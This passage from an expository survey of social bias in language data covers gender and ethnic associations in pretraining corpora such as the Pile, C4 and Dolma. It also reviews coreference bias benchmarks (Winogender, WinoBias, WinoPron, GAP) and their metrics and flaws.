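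Imbalance also affects how much can be learned about associations from a corpus. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) examines the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of web pages, books, papers and other text. Of the distinct words in the Pile, 66% occur with "he" at least once, 44% with "she", and 42% with both. So nearly all the words that occur with "she" also occur with "he", but more than a third of those that occur with "he" never occur with "she". A rare word is more likely to occur near the more common pronoun, so this difference could arise without any stereotype.

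### Religion, ethnicity and the effect of filters

*The Pile* (2021) examined which words were associated with "he" and which with "she". "Military" and "criminal" were associated more with "he", while "little", "married" and "sexual" were associated more with "she". The paper also scored the surrounding words as positive or negative and found no significant difference between men and women. The two results are compatible because a word like "married" can be positive and still be part of a stereotype.

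For religion, "radical" often occurred with "Muslim" and "rational" with "atheist". For race, the developers searched for phrases such as "black man", because "black" alone usually refers to the colour. The four words most strongly linked to Black people were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". Some of these may come from articles that criticise police shootings or defend civil rights, and counting words does not distinguish these from articles that portray Black people as dangerous. The words around all the racial groups were negative on average. The developers think this is probably because news stories often use such phrases to describe suspects.

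FineWeb, a newer open web corpus, shows how much a few types of website can influence these lists. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) uses TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in certain documents but uncommon elsewhere. In a sample of about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), "dating" was strongly associated with "Jewish" (0.21), "Christian" (0.19) and "Muslim" (0.16), but hardly at all with "atheist" (0.01). These associations probably come from dating sites that advertise by religion. They are real, but they are weak evidence of what people believe about Jews or Christians.

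Filtering FineWeb for educational content changed its gender associations. In the general sample, the words linked to "woman" included "love", "dating", "family" and "police". In the filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, they included "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "children", while "man" was linked to "god" and, more weakly, to "war" and "king". The filter removed much of the dating vocabulary and left medical and historical text, which has its own gender associations.

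Filtering can also remove text about particular groups of people. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a web corpus whose builders had dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the dropped documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups with largely sexual content. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientations were the most likely to be filtered out. In a sample of the dropped documents that they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

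They also used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each document was written in. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its labels for longer web pages are uncertain, but the differences are large. An audit of the finished corpus alone would have missed these differences because the removed documents are no longer in it.

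### Jobs in Dolma and ages online

The most detailed count of occupations in a pretraining corpus covers Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection used to train the first OLMo model. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) retrieved 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%.

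They summarised the skew with a score that measures the distance from an even split. With two genders, it simplifies to:

$$\mathrm{STA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n}\left|p_o-0.5\right|$$

Here $p_o$ is the female share for occupation $o$, and $n$ is the number of occupations. The average for Dolma was 0.25, the score of an occupation that is 75% male. Construction scored 0.37 and computing and mathematics 0.32, while cleaning scored 0.02 and healthcare support 0.01.

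Thaler and colleagues attribute Dolma's low scores for cleaners and care workers to the general shortage of women in the corpus, which cancels out the association between women and care work. Women hold most caregiving jobs in the United States, so an even split means that women are far less common in the text than in these jobs. The low scores therefore don't mean that Dolma is free of stereotypes about cleaners and care workers.

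Age allows a more direct comparison with reality because it is a matter of fact. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analysed almost 1.4 million online images and videos. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, but the women in the images were consistently younger than the men. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, yet Google Images showed the men as older. This comparison is only by industry because the census doesn't publish age and gender together for single occupations.

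The researchers had true ages for celebrities. Women pictured on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than men. Each picture shows a person at their real age, so this skew comes from which people appear and how old they are when photographed.

The evidence from text is less direct because it comes from language models rather than word counts. Guilbeault and colleagues took 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", and measured where GPT-2 Large places each one between female and male and between young and old. Categories placed closer to male also tended to be placed closer to old, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other models showed the same pattern. This doesn't establish that the underlying text describes female doctors as younger than male doctors, since senior roles could be linked to both older age and men. *The Male Abstraction Bias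 in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) extends the method to about 100,000 common English words and phrases and finds a weaker pattern, in which more abstract terms lean male. This pattern appears in all 12 models tested for words and phrases together, and in 11 of them for single words.

### Choosing a baseline

The same count can look fair or unfair depending on the comparison, as with care workers in Dolma. In an invented corpus, women are 30% of all the people mentioned and 60% of the nurses. That 60% is twice women's share of the whole corpus, but it is below the 90% of American nurses who are women in the figures that Zhao and colleagues used.

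| Baseline | Expected share of women | Verdict on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | Slightly too many women |
| Workforce | 90% | Far too few women |
| No link between job and gender | 30% | Nursing strongly linked to women |

Comparing gender counts with an even split is easy and needs no outside data. It suits a developer who wants a system to have no expectation about a nurse's gender. But it treats accurate reporting about a mostly female ward as bias, and it can miss a stereotype, as in Dolma, when a general shortage of women in the text offsets it.

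The workforce is a better standard for whether text misrepresents the world, but its figures depend on the country, the year and how statisticians define a job. Both 2018 studies of coreference used Bureau of Labor Statistics data, yet one puts the share of managers who are women at 38.5% and the other at 43%. A web corpus also contains novels, history and news from other countries, which are odd to compare with the current American workforce. Gadhia and colleagues note that the gender make-up of jobs may differ between countries, and they use the 2025 US figures as a reference point, not as a target for models. As with surgeons, a program trained on text that matches the workforce could still learn to assume that every nurse is a woman.

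The third baseline comes closest to the idea of a stereotype, because it compares how a text treats nurses and other people. PMI uses the same comparison. But a corpus with almost no women would pass this test if they were equally rare in every job. Applying the test to a figure such as Bergsma and Lin's 9.2% for "doctor" also requires a count of all the men and women in the text. If women's share of everyone in that news was close to the 20% or less in OntoNotes, doctors were more often male than people in the news generally. This is only a rough guide, because the two sources count different things.

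For ethnicity and religion, there is often no external standard, such as a census, to compare text statistics with. For example, Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally coloured words near "Jewish" in C4 were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Within C4, the gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. Sources can be compared in this way, but deciding which of them is neutral is a political judgment.

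### From counts to learning

Dodge and colleagues also tested whether a model favoured the same group as the text. They used UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model pretrained on C4, and gave it 294,000 questions about pairs of people from different ethnic groups. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman take classes together, and the model has to choose which is a bad driver, although nothing in the text indicates an answer. UnifiedQA tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab", as expected from the word counts. But results for two groups could match the prediction by chance, and the model had also been trained on question-answering data. Dodge and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link.

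With 220 occupations, Thaler and colleagues had a stronger test. The base OLMo model's choices of gender correlated with the counts in Dolma, and its average distance from an even split was larger, 0.35 compared with 0.25. After further training on instructions and preferred answers, the final version wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. Anyone who knew only the Dolma counts would have predicted the wrong overall direction for this version. (The researchers had to use questions for the tuned models and unfinished sentences for the base model, so part of the change may come from the prompts.)

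Counts can also fail to predict what a model does with individual words. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studies systems that translate speech into languages where many nouns have a masculine and a feminine form. Their training data had a clear masculine skew, but none of the systems closely followed the pattern of choosing whichever form of each word was more frequent in the data.

One reason is that grammar and context often identify the antecedent in ordinary news text, so a system can have learned a gender preference that rarely affects its answers. Zhao and colleagues swapped male and female references in the OntoNotes development set and replaced names with neutral codes so that they would not reveal gender. They then tested two systems that had been trained on the original, mostly male text. The neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, and that of an older statistical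 system from 61.3 to 60.3.

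## Tests that change only the pronoun

Ordinary news text contains so many other clues that a coreference system's gender preferences may rarely show. In 2018, two research teams independently wrote test sentences with fewer clues. Rudinger and colleagues wrote the Winogender schemas, and Zhao and colleagues wrote WinoBias. Both teams adapted an older kind of puzzle, the Winograd schema, in which a small change of wording changes whom a pronoun refers to. These puzzles are fairly easy for people but should be hard for a program that relies on simple statistics.

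The 2018 tests also vary the gender of the pronoun, which should not change the answer. Two sentences that differ only in the pronoun are called a minimal pair. If a system links "he" to the engineer but "she" to the client in such a pair, the pronoun must have caused the difference.

### The paramedic and the passenger

Each Winogender schema has one person identified by occupation and a second person, whom Rudinger and colleagues call the participant. Both sentences for "paramedic" begin "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though". If the sentence continues "she knew it was too late", "she" is the paramedic, because a passenger receiving CPR is unconscious. If it continues "she was already dead", "she" is the passenger, because a dead paramedic can't perform CPR. Neither inference depends on gender, so the answer should stay the same with "he" or "they".

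The two endings also reveal systems that ignore the sentence's meaning. A system that always chooses the paramedic gets only one of the two endings right.

The researchers wrote 120 such templates, two for each of 60 occupations. Each template has one version with a specific participant ("the passenger") and one with "someone", and each version comes with three pronouns. The full set therefore has 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences, including 240 pairs that differ only in whether the pronoun is masculine or feminine.

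Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged whom the pronoun referred to in each Winogender sentence, and 94.9% of their 7,200 answers matched the intended one. The majority agreed with the researchers on all but two sentences, both of which contained "they". Agreement was only 86.5% on published Winograd schemas included in the same task. People generally find the Winogender sentences clear, so ambiguity doesn't excuse a system that changes its answer when the pronoun changes.

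### How three systems answered

Rudinger and colleagues tested Stanford's rule-based system, a statistical system from 2013 and a neural system from 2016. The rule-based system resolved the male and female pronouns differently in 68% of the 240 pairs, the statistical system in 28% and the neural system in 13%.

All three linked male pronouns to the occupation more often than female ones. The correct share is 50% for every pronoun.

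| System | "He" linked to occupation | "She" linked to occupation | "They" linked to occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 87% | 80% | 36% |

The neural system's 13% was the lowest of the three figures, and the table suggests this was because it linked most singular pronouns to the occupation, even when the sentence's ending pointed to the other person. Its answers therefore had little room to differ between "he" and "she". The systems often linked "they" to neither person, possibly because "they" can also be plural.

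The researchers also looked separately at sentences they call "gotchas", where guessing from the occupation's majority gender gives the wrong answer. In one, a librarian helps a child choose a book "because he liked to encourage reading". Most librarians are women, so a system that relies on the stereotype will take "he" to be the child. A sentence is also a gotcha if the pronoun matches the occupation's majority gender but refers to the participant. Every minimal pair contains one gotcha and one ordinary sentence, so each figure in the next table is the percentage of correct answers on 120 sentences.

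| System | "She", ordinary | "She", gotcha | "He", ordinary | "He", gotcha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 38.3 | 10.0 | 51.7 | 37.5 |
| Statistical | 50.8 | 45.8 | 61.7 | 40.0 |
| Neural | 50.8 | 36.7 | 49.2 | 46.7 |

Every system did worse on the gotchas, but by very different amounts. The rule-based system got 46 ordinary sentences with female pronouns right and only 12 gotchas. The neural system got 59 ordinary sentences with male pronouns right and 56 gotchas, a difference too small to mean much on its own. Accuracy was also low throughout, and guessing at random between the two people would beat most of these figures.

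To see whether the errors followed the gender make-up of each job, the researchers gave every occupation a score. There are four sentences with each pronoun for each occupation $o$, so the score is:

$$b_o = 100\times\left(\frac{n_{\text{she}}}{4}-\frac{n_{\text{he}}}{4}\right)$$

Here $n_{\text{she}}$ and $n_{\text{he}}$ are the numbers of sentences in which the system links the pronoun to the occupation. A score of 0 means no difference, and −100 means that the system always links "he" to the occupation and never "she". The correlations of this score with women's share of each occupation were:

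| Source of women's share | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web news (Bergsma and Lin's list) | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| US employment figures | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The correlation of 0.87 isn't surprising, since the rule-based system looks up gender in this same list. The correlation of 0.31 is weak, with employment figures accounting for only about a tenth of the variation between occupations (0.31² ≈ 0.10). But the score moves in steps of 25 points, and one odd sentence can shift an occupation by a whole step, which tends to weaken any correlation.

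### Why no manager was a woman

A gender skew can be larger in a system's output than in the workforce, as it is for "manager." In the figures Rudinger and colleagues used, 38.5% of American managers are women, but female mentions make up only 5.18% of the total in Bergsma and Lin's web news. None of the three systems linked a female pronoun to the manager.

The drop from 38.5% to 5.18% happens in the text, and the drop to zero happens because a coreference system has to choose one candidate. Suppose a system has learned that about one manager in twenty is a woman and has no other information. It links "she" to the candidate with the highest score, so if "manager" scores slightly lower than "customer" in every sentence, the system never links "she" to the manager, instead of doing so one time in twenty.

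The zero comes from only four test sentences, the ones about a manager with a female pronoun. The three systems gave twelve answers between them, and "manager" was the right answer for only six. The researchers also picked "manager" as an example because it is striking, so it illustrates the mechanism well but doesn't show how often the mechanism produces a zero.

### WinoBias and the stereotype gap

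WinoBias is larger, with 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations. Zhao and colleagues took 40 occupations from US labour statistics, half of them held mostly by men and half mostly by women. They later renamed a few for clarity. According to the WinoBias project page, for example, "sewer" became "tailor", presumably because "sewer" can also mean a drain.

The sentences follow two patterns. In Type 1, one person does something involving another, and a clause with a pronoun explains why. An invented example is "The lawyer phoned the hairdresser because she needed a haircut." Grammatically, "she" could be either person, but the lawyer is presumably the one who needs a haircut. Since most lawyers are men, this sentence is anti-stereotypical, meaning that the pronoun doesn't match the majority gender of the occupation it refers to. Changing "she" to "he" makes the sentence pro-stereotypical.

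In Type 2, the pronoun is the object of a second verb, as in "The lawyer phoned the hairdresser and then thanked her for the appointment." Grammar alone shows that "her" is the hairdresser, because the lawyer does the thanking and English would require "herself" if the lawyer were also being thanked. The researchers expected systems to do well on Type 2 because both grammar and meaning point to the same person.

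They scored the answers with F1, which combines how many of a system's links are correct with how many of the correct links it finds. The stereotype gap is the score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. For the neural system, a 2017 design that was the best published at the time, the gap on Type 1 was:

$$76.0-49.4=26.6$$

The next table gives all six results on the half of WinoBias that the researchers used for development. (The printed gaps sometimes differ from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.)

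| System | Sentences | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | Type 1 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Neural | Type 2 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |
| Statistical | Type 1 | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.6 |
| Statistical | Type 2 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 15.7 |
| Rule-based | Type 1 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| Rule-based | Type 2 | 50.5 | 29.2 | 21.3 |

The six gaps average 21.15, which the paper reports as 21.1, and all are statistically significant. A system passes WinoBias only if it is equally accurate on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types, so every system failed.

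The direction of the bias is clear, but its size depends on which sentences are in the test. On the other half of the sentences, kept for a final test, the six gaps average about 18, and the statistical system's Type 1 gap is 4.6 instead of 10.6, even though both halves follow the same two patterns and use the same occupations.

### Ordinary text with the genders swapped

The sentences in WinoBias were written to be hard. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in OntoNotes, the neural system's score fell by only 0.5 points. They concluded that enough other clues can often override a system's gender bias.

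This is plausible, since the WinoBias sentences contain few other clues. In "The lawyer phoned the hairdresser because she needed a haircut", a system that can't infer who needs the haircut has little information besides gender for resolving "she".

The WinoBias results only partly support this explanation. The neural system's gap fell from 26.6 on Type 1 to 13.5 on Type 2, where grammar settles the answer, and the rule-based system's gap fell too. But the statistical system's gap was larger on Type 2. So a clear grammatical clue doesn't always reduce the gap, perhaps because some systems don't recognise it.

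Another, less reassuring explanation for the small change on OntoNotes is that the score covers every kind of expression, including companies, places and people whom the text names repeatedly, and most of these links don't depend on anyone's gender. Suppose that 2% of the links in a corpus require a system to connect a gendered pronoun with a job title, and that swapping the genders lowers its score on these by 25 points. The overall score would fall by about 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 points, the same as the actual drop, but a user who reads only about female surgeons would experience the full 25-point drop. A separate score for pronouns that refer to people identified by occupation would have shown whether this explanation is right, but the researchers didn't report one. On the other hand, mistakes in the automatic swapping could account for part of the small drop.

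### Comparing the two designs

| | Winogender | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 60 | 40 |
| Sentences | 720 | 3,160 |
| People in each sentence | An occupation and a participant | Two occupations |
| Pronouns | Female, male and "they" | Female and male |
| Sentences that grammar alone can settle | Not separated | Type 2 |
| Human check | Ten workers per sentence | None comparable |
| Main measure | Pairs with different answers | Stereotype gap |

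Stereotypes are harder for a system to resist when a sentence contains two occupations. In the sentence about the haircut, a system may choose the wrong answer because it associates lawyers with men or because it associates hairdressers with women, and both associations favor the same error. Participants such as "client" or "someone" have weaker gender associations, so a wrong answer in Winogender is easier to attribute to the occupation. WinoBias is therefore the harder test, while Winogender is better for studying a single occupation.

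The two measures also differ, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Take a system that always chooses one of the two people. Let $p$ be the share of minimal pairs in which it is right only about the pro-stereotypical sentence, and $q$ the share in which it is right only about the anti-stereotypical one. Then:

$$\text{changed answers}=p+q \qquad \text{stereotype gap}=p-q$$

Three invented systems, each tested on 100 pairs, show what follows from this.

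| System | Right on both | Right on pro- only | Right on anti- only | Wrong on both | Changed answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0 |

System A's answers follow stereotypes. System B's answers are just as sensitive to the pronoun, but not in a stereotyped way. System C looks perfectly fair on both measures without using the meaning of the sentence. It might simply choose whichever person comes first.

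Averaging the accuracy figures for the two pronouns gives the stereotype gap for Winogender as well. It is about 21 points for the rule-based system, 13 for the statistical one and 8 for the neural one, while the shares of changed answers are 68%, 28% and 13%. The real systems could also link a pronoun to neither person, so the formulas above apply only roughly. The rule-based system's two figures are so far apart partly because it links "he" to jobs of all kinds much more often than "she". This makes it more accurate on male nurses as well as male engineers, which makes the gap smaller. Assuming that anyone with a job is a man is also a gender bias, but it may not show up in the stereotype gap.

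In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) point out that researchers usually treat a dataset and its measure as a unit, although either measure could be used with either set of sentences. Two papers that both report "gender bias on WinoBias" may therefore have measured different things.

Porada argues that tests of the same ability should also agree on which systems are better, a property called convergent validity. The rule-based system is the most biased on both 2018 tests, but the neural system is the least biased on Winogender and the statistical system is the least biased on WinoBias. This discrepancy is weak evidence against either test, because the two teams used different neural systems, sentences and measures.

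### What the sentences assume

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited four bias benchmarks, including Winogender and WinoBias, in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. According to Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh's summary in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), they found unstated assumptions, ambiguities and inconsistencies, and it was often unclear what the benchmarks measured or which behaviour they tested.

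The WinoBias list of occupations uses the share of women in each job as a stand-in for what people believe about the job. It counts a job as female if more than half of the people who do it are women, so editors (52%) count as female and salespeople (48%) as male. A sentence about a male editor is then as "anti-stereotypical" as one about a male secretary, although 95% of secretaries are women and few readers would be surprised by a male editor. Including the near-even jobs probably makes the average gap smaller than it would be for strong stereotypes alone.

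Both tests also attribute gender bias to the occupation, but verbs and objects can have gender associations too. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) reports that the measured bias of the language model GPT-2 XL changed when the analysis gave more weight to the verb or the object. When "someone" replaced the occupation, the male bias dropped considerably, which suggests that the occupation still matters a lot. Swapping only the pronoun shows that a system's answer depends on gender, but it can't show which other word in the sentence the system associates with gender.

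### Repairing the Winogender schemas

In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found several kinds of faults in the Winogender templates, including an uneven mix of grammatical forms. Of the 120 templates, 89 use subject forms such as "he" and "she", 27 use possessives such as "his", and only 4 use object forms such as "him". Winogender scores treat all of these as equivalent, so they give almost no information about how systems handle "him".

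Some pairs of templates also broke the rule that both sentences must be identical until the pronoun. In one, a counselor discloses to a patient that she has a duty to report certain issues. In its partner, the patient discloses to the counselor that he has a history of substance abuse. The two people have swapped places, so the pronoun refers to the person mentioned first in both sentences. A system can therefore get both right by always picking that person, a shortcut that paired endings should prevent. There were also typing errors, and 17% of the templates needed a different verb for "they" ("they were", but "she was"), so more than the pronoun changed.

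The repaired dataset, WinoPron, has 120 templates for each of the three grammatical forms. It also adds "xe", a recently coined gender-neutral pronoun, which brings the total to 1,440 sentences. A third annotator, who hadn't written the templates, judged 98.2% of them to have a single correct antecedent.

All nine systems tested scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by 10 points on average. The corrected faults explain only part of the drop. LingMess, a specialised coreference system, had the largest drop, from 85.5 to 64.4, but it scored only 8.5 on "xe", which wasn't in the original test. FLAN-T5-xxl, a general language model, fell from 97.5 to 88.8, and "xe" explains very little of that, since the model scored 87.3 on it. Grammatical form mattered more, with scores of 96.7 on subject forms, 90.7 on possessives and 79.1 on object forms. The model's score on subject forms is close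 to its original Winogender score, so Winogender probably looked easier mainly because three quarters of its templates use these forms.

Object forms were harder for every system. Gautam and colleagues suggest that this is partly because "him" is only about half as common as "he" or "his" in large pretraining corpora. They don't rule out other reasons, including peculiarities of their own sentences.

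### Telling bias from inability

A system can get "The cashier told the customer that her shift ended soon" wrong because it doesn't associate cashiers with women, or because it doesn't understand shifts. An accuracy score mixes the two. Gautam and colleagues separate them in three steps:

1. Keep the template pairs for which the system links every pronoun to one of the two people, right or wrong. This leaves out cases where it didn't really attempt the task.
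2. Of these, keep the pairs in which it gets both endings right with at least one pronoun. The system has then shown that it can solve this pair.
3. Look for another pronoun with which it fails on the same pair.

In the cashier example, the other ending is that the customer's card was declined. Suppose a system gets both endings right with "his", but with "her" it chooses the customer both times. Its correct answers with "his" show that it can tell whose shift and whose card these are, so the pronoun probably caused the failure with "her". The researchers call this a negative bias between "her" and "cashier". Choosing the cashier both times would be a positive bias. If the system had failed with every pronoun, they would not count the pair.

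Bias can be measured as the share of biased results among the pairs a system can solve, so that a system doesn't score as more biased simply because it is weak. By this measure, the smaller version of the SpanBERT system was more biased than the larger one. Counting only solvable pairs also mattered more for the smaller version, which scored 61.6 overall but got both endings right in only 24.3% of cases, about as often as guessing would.

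Some of SpanBERT's biases followed stereotypes and others didn't. The smaller version associated "she" with machinists, and the larger one associated "she" with hairdressers and painters. The researchers compared the lists of occupations associated with pronouns using the Jaccard index, the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For "she", the overlap between the two versions was only 0.15. The overlap between "she" and the object form "her" was zero in both versions. The smaller version had a positive bias between "manager" and "them" but a negative one between "manager" and "their".

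Gautam and colleagues take this as evidence that each grammatical form has its own biases. They may be right, but the test doesn't quite establish it, because it has only one pair of templates for each combination of occupation and form. The sentences with "them" about a manager therefore differ from those with "their" in more than the pronoun, and the contradiction could come from the other words. Checking this would require several templates for each combination. The researchers acknowledge that their results are only one point in a range of possible ones.

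Researchers still use Winogender despite its faults. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls it "an exceptionally clean test bed" because each pronoun appears equally often and the correct answers follow from the templates. The equal number of pronouns is a strength, but the sentences around them can still be flawed. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) uses the original 720 sentences to test a method for removing bias from language models, and *The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses both 2018 tests to compare language models' confidence with their accuracy.

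### Small changes of wording

Even a faultless test sentence is only one of many that could test the same thing. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) rewrote the Winogender sentences in ways that shouldn't change who the pronoun refers to. In one of the originals, an engineer informed a client that he would need to make all future payments on time. They replaced "future" with "upcoming", described the engineer as cruel, or added a clause such as "who just returned from the beach" after one of the two people. They then counted how often five systems gave different answers for "he" and "she". The table shows four of these systems. The two called UnifiedQA are question-answering models, and the others are coreference systems.

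| Version of the sentences | SpanBERT | Longformer | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.83% | 9.16% | 5.83% | 15.41% |
| Synonyms | 7.92% | 12.08% | 7.50% | 15.83% |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.50% | 10.08% | 5.50% | 23.50% |
| Clause after the participant | 10.33% | 8.83% | 8.00% | 15.75% |

The synonyms had a small effect. SpanBERT's rise from 5.83% to 7.92% means that 19 of the 240 pairs changed instead of 14, and five pairs is a weak basis for ranking systems. The effect of the added clauses is more worrying. SpanBERT's figure is more than twice as high when the clause about going to the beach describes the participant as when it describes the person with the occupation. The large UnifiedQA model shows the opposite pattern. SpanBERT and the small UnifiedQA model are tied on the original sentences, but which one has the higher figure after the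 clause is added depends on whom it describes.

Selvam and colleagues attribute this to tendencies in the systems that have nothing to do with jobs. For example, a system might tend to link "she" to the nearest person, and adding a clause changes which person is nearest. Winogender would count the resulting differences as occupational bias. This explanation fits the results for the clauses, but they didn't test it directly.

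Their rewrites with adjectives are harder to interpret. These rewrites raised the large UnifiedQA model's figure as high as 25.45%, but the adjectives include "beautiful", "gentle", "aggressive" and "strong", which have their own gender associations. If a system links "he" to an aggressive engineer more readily, the cause may be a stereotype about aggression. That would also be a social bias, but not the one the sentence was written to test. Seshadri and colleagues found that results were similarly sensitive to wording in four other language tasks.

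Every version in the table still produced some differences between "he" and "she", but the rewrites undermine the use of Winogender to rank systems. Rudinger and colleagues had not intended that use. They presented the schemas as a diagnostic test, meant more to detect gender bias than to measure its severity.

### Why passing proves less than failing

Rudinger and colleagues describe their test as having high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value. The terms come from medicine, where most people who test positive on such a test have the disease, but so do many who test negative.

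The two sentences are identical except for the pronoun, and people agree that the answer is the same for both, so a system that answers them differently is wrongly relying on the pronoun. One such failure doesn't show that a stereotype about the occupation is the cause, since a tendency to link "she" to the nearest person could also produce it. But if a system fails much more often when the pronoun goes against the occupation's majority gender, as all three systems did in WinoBias, a tendency unrelated to occupations is an unlikely explanation.

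A pass, by contrast, can have several causes. One is that the system always guesses the same label. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), who included a version of Winogender in *SuperGLUE*, a collection of tests for language systems, warned that such a system gets a perfect score for treating the genders equally, so the score means little without high accuracy.

A system can also have a preference that is too weak to change its answers on the test sentences. Suppose a system gives "surgeon" a score of 3.0 as the antecedent of "he" and 1.5 as the antecedent of "she", and gives "patient" 1.0 for both. It picks the surgeon both times and passes. If "patient" scored 2.0 for both pronouns in a less clear sentence, the system would link "he" to the surgeon and "she" to the patient, although its preference had not changed.

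Winogender also has only four male-female sentence pairs for each occupation. A system that changed its answer in half of all possible sentences about managers would still have a one in sixteen chance of passing all four pairs even if they were independent, which they aren't, because they come from two templates. A system that passed for all 60 occupations might still have stereotypes about religion, age or family roles, which neither test covers.

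Recent systems may also have seen the test sentences in pretraining, since Winogender and WinoBias are available online. A model could then do well on them and still be biased elsewhere. Gautam and colleagues did not release WinoPron in plain text for this reason, but they still advise caution with models trained on data from after August 2024.

As models become more accurate, a larger share of their remaining mistakes can follow gender stereotypes. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) compared models of different sizes on a version of Winogender recast as an inference task. The larger models were more accurate and changed their answers with the pronoun less often. But 41% of the largest DeBERTa model's mistakes were ones it would have avoided with the other pronoun, compared with 20% for the smallest. All of the largest model's mistakes of this kind followed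 the stereotype. Its users wouldn't necessarily see more of them, because it made fewer mistakes in total. The results suggest that errors caused by poor understanding disappeared faster than those caused by gender.

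## Tests built from naturally occurring sentences

Researchers wrote the short sentences in Winogender and WinoBias to be hard. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, object that such sentences are unlike the text coreference systems are trained on. Given an unfamiliar kind of sentence, a system may default to whatever is most common overall, such as male doctors, even if it would use the context in an ordinary sentence. The gap on hand-written sentences could therefore be larger than the gap users experience.

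Sentences in the hand-written test sets Winogender and WinoBias average 14.3 words, compared with 29.8 for GAP, a collection of passages from Wikipedia. GAP has only slightly more passages than the two hand-written sets have sentences, but it contains 17 times as many different words.

### Ambiguous pronouns in Wikipedia

In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) collected 4,454 passages that each contain a pronoun and two names it could refer to. In one, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's curling team and moves back to Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days". Both athletes are women, so the pronoun's gender doesn't show which of them "she" is. The reader has to notice that Fujisawa is the one moving back.

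The researchers searched Wikipedia for passages with a pronoun before, between or after two names. The search found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so they sampled the results to get equal numbers. Three people labelled each passage, and all three agreed on 73% of them. The researchers discarded the 2% with no majority and the passages in which both names belonged to the same person. Many of the latter were about women with a stage name or a married name, so the researchers dropped some passages about men to restore the balance.

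GAP's bias score is a system's F1 on feminine pronouns divided by its F1 on masculine ones. A score of 1 means that the system does equally well on both, and a score below 1 means that it does worse on women. These are the results on the half of GAP meant for development:

| Method | Masculine | Feminine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 55.4 | 45.5 | 0.82 |
| System from 2015 | 58.5 | 51.3 | 0.88 |
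| System from 2016 | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 |
| System from 2017 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 |
| Name with the same grammatical role | 67.1 | 63.1 | 0.94 |
| Random name | 43.6 | 39.3 | 0.90 |

All four coreference systems did worse on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones. Picking a name at random also does worse on them, with a feminine-to-masculine score ratio of 0.90. A random choice can't favour either gender, so something in the passages must make the feminine pronouns harder.

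### Longer lists of names

Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, found the reason by marking every personal name in the test passages by hand. The passages with feminine pronouns contain 6.30 names on average and those with masculine pronouns 5.55, so a random guess is less likely to be right for a feminine pronoun. The correct name is also further from the pronoun in the feminine passages, on average the 2.32nd closest name compared with the 1.86th in the masculine ones. Without using gender at all, a program that always picks the closest name has a ratio of 0.85, while one that always picks the third closest has a ratio of 1.27 and looks biased towards women.

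Kocijan and colleagues corrected for this by giving some passages more weight than others. If $M_k$ and $F_k$ are the masculine and feminine passages with exactly $k$ names, the weights $w_i$ have to satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in M_k} w_i=\sum_{i\in F_k} w_i$$

for every $k$. The same condition applies to passages in which the correct name is the $k$-th closest. Many sets of weights would do, so the researchers chose the one that disturbs the rest of the data least. With these weights, random guessing scores exactly 1.

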